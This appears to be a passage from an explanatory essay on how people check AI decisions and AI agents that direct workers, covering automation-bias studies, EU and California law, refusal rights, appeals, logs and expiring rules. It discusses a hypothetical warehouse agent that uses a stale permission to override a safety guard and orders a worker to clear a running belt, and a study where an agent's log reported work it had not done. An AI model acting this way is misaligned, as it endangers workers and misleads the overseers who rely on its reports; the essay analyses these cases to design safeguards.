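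Reviewers can fail to correct even an obvious error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. When the pupil deserved 8, teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points away from the fair one if the original mark supposedly came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points away if it supposedly came from an AI. In the paper's regression, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the pupil deserved only 2, it made no clear difference whether the mark was attributed to a colleague or an AI.

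The AI label mattered, but less than seeing a wrong mark from anyone. Teachers who thought a colleague had made the mistake still left nearly half of the error in place on average, so human second-checkers are not an especially high standard for comparison.

The name an employer gives a system may also affect how well people check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave personnel and finance managers identical documents containing errors, and said that an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee had written them. Across all the managers, the label had no significant effect. But among the 23 per cent of the 1,261 managers surveyed whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisational charts, the "AI employee" label reduced the share of errors caught by seven percentage points compared with the "tool" label. These managers also assigned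 less of the responsibility to themselves and more to the AI, and asked more often for somebody else to check the work. The finding needs replicating because it appeared in only one subgroup, and organisations that put AI on the chart differ from others in many ways.

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammogram experiment in which radiologists trusted the machine too much. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of images correctly when the supposed AI was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Radiologists can evidently make both mistakes, so simply telling reviewers to be more sceptical,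 or less, will not fix the problem.

### When review works

Doctors sometimes do better with an AI than without one. O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, had general cardiologists assess 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Each patient got one assessment from a doctor with AI help and another from a doctor without it. Specialists who did not know which was which found clinically significant errors in 13.1 per cent of the assisted assessments and 24.3 per cent of the unassisted ones. The doctors also caught some of the AI's fabrications, such as an abnormality of the heart muscle that was in none of the reports. The AI withdrew that claim after a cardiologist questioned it.

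That trial shows that the AI helped the doctors, but not how much the doctors improved on the AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students working with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either the students or the model alone. Recruiters have also improved on an AI's results. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), an AI's lists of recommended candidates scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, while the candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791. The candidates recruiters found by hand scored slightly higher, at 0.813.

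The cardiologists had the original scans and test results, whereas many reviewers lack such evidence. Child-abuse hotline staff, who caught many faulty risk scores, also had the families' records. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs (expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from the organisation) and recommends testing whether reviewers can change outcomes. One simple test would be to slip known errors into the reviewer's queue and count how many go uncorrected.

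These checks take up time that the software was supposed to save. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that an official who properly checks an AI's analysis has to repeat most of the work. Suppose, to make up an example, that an AI agent sends staff 1,000 instructions a month, 10 of them harmful. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take about 33 hours. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the harmful instructions, about the rate in the programming study, and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the others will stop four harmful instructions and about 20 harmless ones.

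Spending 20 minutes on each of the 50 instructions that concern machinery, large payments or someone's job would make more sense and take half as long in total. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar division, in which people approve each high-stakes decision, monitor the rest for exceptions, and periodically review overall performance. The weakness is that someone has to decide in advance which instructions are dangerous.

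### What the law requires in December 2026

European law relies heavily on human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

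The word "solely" creates a large exemption for decisions that involve people. Regulators say that a token human gesture does not count as involvement, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A European employer who copied Andon Labs' dismissal procedure could still argue that people made the decision, but the argument's success would depend on how seriously those people had considered other options.

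The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include software that employers use to recruit, evaluate or dismiss workers. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output (quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). Mona, which hires and directs staff in Stockholm, would probably count as high-risk.

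Article 14 does not yet apply to such systems, however. The EU postponed the high-risk rules with an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first.

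The strongest protections are in the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Article 11 lets workers request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. This would have helped the drivers who received standard emails after deactivation.

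Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four had missed it. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so most of the roughly 43 million platform workers in the EU cannot yet rely on it against the platform. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) note in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the late countries risk fines. The directive would not help Mona's baristas in any case, because a café is not a labour platform.

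In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It would also have required a human reviewer when employers relied primarily on such a system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October.

### Saying who gave the order, and why

An employer can also give workers a way to check the directives they receive. The easiest is to label each message with its source, for example "An AI agent wrote this and no manager has approved it." A worker who reads that will not assume that an experienced supervisor has already considered the risks.

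Labels would probably help most against unethical instructions, because people in earlier experiments resisted these more when they came from an AI supervisor. The drawback is that people also resisted an AI's good moral advice.

A warning about errors works better than a label alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students classified imaginary tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Students who read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than those who read that it was right 80 per cent of the time. But in a later experiment, people who used the AI with a warning still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI.

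An AI agent's label should not make it sound like a colleague. Emma Wiles remarked that people who call their spreadsheet Steve may eventually become convinced that Steve made the mistake (reprinted in PYMNTS, *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*, 2026).

Requiring an agent to give reasons is useful when the worker can check them, as Mona's baristas could with the eggs. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about the fairness of an AI's recommendations improved people's hypothetical parole decisions. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias among doctors and can increase trust in wrong advice. For a new employee who cannot test it, a plausible reason may be worse than none.

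### Refusal and appeal

A right to refuse works faster than any review because an instruction has no effect until the worker carries it out. EU safety law has contained a narrow version of this right since 1989. Employers may not penalise workers who leave their workplace because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, regardless of whether a person or a program told them to stay.

A right to refuse an automated instruction must include protection from penalties. Every refusal by an Uber driver counted against them, so drivers hardly had such a right. Legal protection may not be enough, since many volunteers in the Manitoba experiment told the robot they wanted to stop and then carried on renaming files. It would probably help if staff could refuse by pressing a single button and their employer regularly told them about times when someone had been right to press it.

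When a worker refuses an instruction, somebody else may have to do the job. The worker may also be calling the instruction unsafe only because it is unpleasant. Employers therefore need a way to settle the disagreement, and an appeal provides one.

An appeal goes to someone who can reverse the directive and undo its effects. It suits decisions such as a dismissal or a cut in hours, where the employer can later restore the job or the pay. Appeals have the same weakness that Green identified in after-the-fact review, because the injured person has to know about the procedure and have the energy to use it. The deadline for a decision also matters, since two weeks may be reasonable for a disputed rating but is a long time for someone waiting to get back an account they need to earn their rent.

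### A responsible employer and an open log

Refusal and appeal are of little use if nobody can say who the employer is. Food-delivery couriers in Germany may get their instructions from a platform's app but have a contract with a subcontractor. In *Employees without Employers* (2026), Bronowicka and Kocher support a proposal from the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, to make platforms employ couriers directly. Couriers could then complain to an employer that controls the app. The change would presumably also raise platforms' costs, and some might respond by hiring fewer people.

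Andon Labs met this condition because it legally employed the shop's staff and was liable for Luna's schedules. The person responsible for an agent needs the power to switch it off. If a company instead named a junior manager who did not understand the agent and could not change it, the company would only have someone to blame, as Detroit's police chief blamed his detectives.

Logs let other people find out what an agent did. If subpostmasters had been able to inspect Horizon's records, many of them could have challenged the shortfalls. But a log can be too long to read, or wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In one case, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two.

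The researchers then designed a clearer display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they missed something. So logs seem more useful for investigating a known problem than for noticing a new one. An independent system should record what was actually ordered, paid or sent, because an agent's account of its own work may contain the same mistake as the work. Logs of an AI boss's messages also include the workers' replies, so employers need to limit who can read them and for how long.

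### Directives that expire

If a program's rule has an expiry date, it lapses unless a named person renews it. This makes the rule less like Latour's door-closer, which stays in service by default, and more like his porter.

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. This is weaker than an expiry date, because the system keeps running in the meantime and an evaluation need not lead anyone to reconsider whether to have it. With an expiry date, whoever wanted to keep the system would have to justify it.

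There is little direct evidence on how well this would work for software. Busy managers may renew everything without reading it. Rules can also lapse at a bad moment, as Luna's rule on lateness in effect did. An employer would do better to set early expiry dates for unusual permissions and later ones for rules that staff have organised their lives around.

### An unsafe instruction

Suppose an AI agent runs the evening shift in a small warehouse. At 9.40 p.m. a conveyor belt jams. The agent messages a worker to clear the jam by hand and leave the belt running, because restarting it takes 15 minutes and the lorry leaves at ten. Opening the safety guard normally stops the belt, but last month a manager gave the agent permission to override the guard during a repair, and nobody withdrew it.

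| Check | When it takes effect | What it does here |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date on the override | Before the message | Keeps the guard working, so the belt stops when the worker opens it |
| Human approval for instructions about machinery | Before the message | Stops the instruction if the reviewer notices that the belt will be running |
| Label and reasons | As the worker reads | Show that no manager approved it and that the agent's reason is the lorry |
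| Protected refusal | Before the worker reaches in | Stops the instruction |
| Appeal to a duty manager | Minutes later, if someone answers | Confirms the refusal and cancels any penalty |
| Responsible employer | Mostly afterwards | Gives the company a reason to prevent this, and the worker someone to sue |
| Log | Afterwards | Shows how the override stayed in force |

The expiry date is the most reliable check in this case because it does not depend on anybody being alert at 9.40 in the evening. But it works only because the danger came from an old permission. If the guard had been broken instead, the worker's refusal would be the last safeguard against an injury. The label and the stated reason make refusal more likely, since a worker who sees that the agent sent the message because of a lorry can judge whether that justifies risking a hand.

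An unlawful instruction can be harder to catch than a dangerous one. Luna's seven-day schedule did not look alarming, and an employee who needed money might have been glad of the extra shift. A right to refuse does not help employees who do not know that a schedule is unlawful. Software that rejected a seventh working day would have stopped the schedule before anyone saw it. It would also have rejected lawful exceptions, so a manager would need a way to approve those, preferably for a limited time.

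### The case for leaving rules alone

Checking whether a rule is justified in each case can destroy the coordination that makes rules useful. If drivers routinely asked whether a particular red light was justified, nobody could safely drive on green.

The damage grows with the number of people involved. Suppose a delivery needs ten people to do their parts on time, and any one of them can halt it by questioning an instruction. If each person does so once in 100 deliveries, independently of the others, about 90 per cent of deliveries go smoothly (0.99 to the power of ten). If each does so once in ten deliveries, only about 35 per cent go smoothly, even if every question is sensible.

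Questioning can also make decisions worse, as it arguably did when Kentucky's judges overruled the risk score. A workplace where everyone may challenge the rota will tend to favour confident people, as Luna's leniency did.

This is a strong argument against inviting people to reconsider every directive as it arrives, but a much weaker one against letting them challenge a rule later. American labour arbitrators have long applied the principle "obey now, grieve later", under which an employee normally carries out a disputed order and files a complaint afterwards. They make exceptions for unsafe or illegal orders, because back pay can make up for a bad shift but not for a lost hand. Similarly, a driver can wait at a badly timed red light and write to the council later.

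The argument also assumes that other people are relying on the directive. Thousands of drivers rely on a traffic light, and a shop's staff rely on the rota once the agent has published it. The message about the conveyor belt went to one worker, a minute after the agent composed it. So far only a lorry's departure had been arranged around it, so stopping to question it would at most have delayed a delivery.
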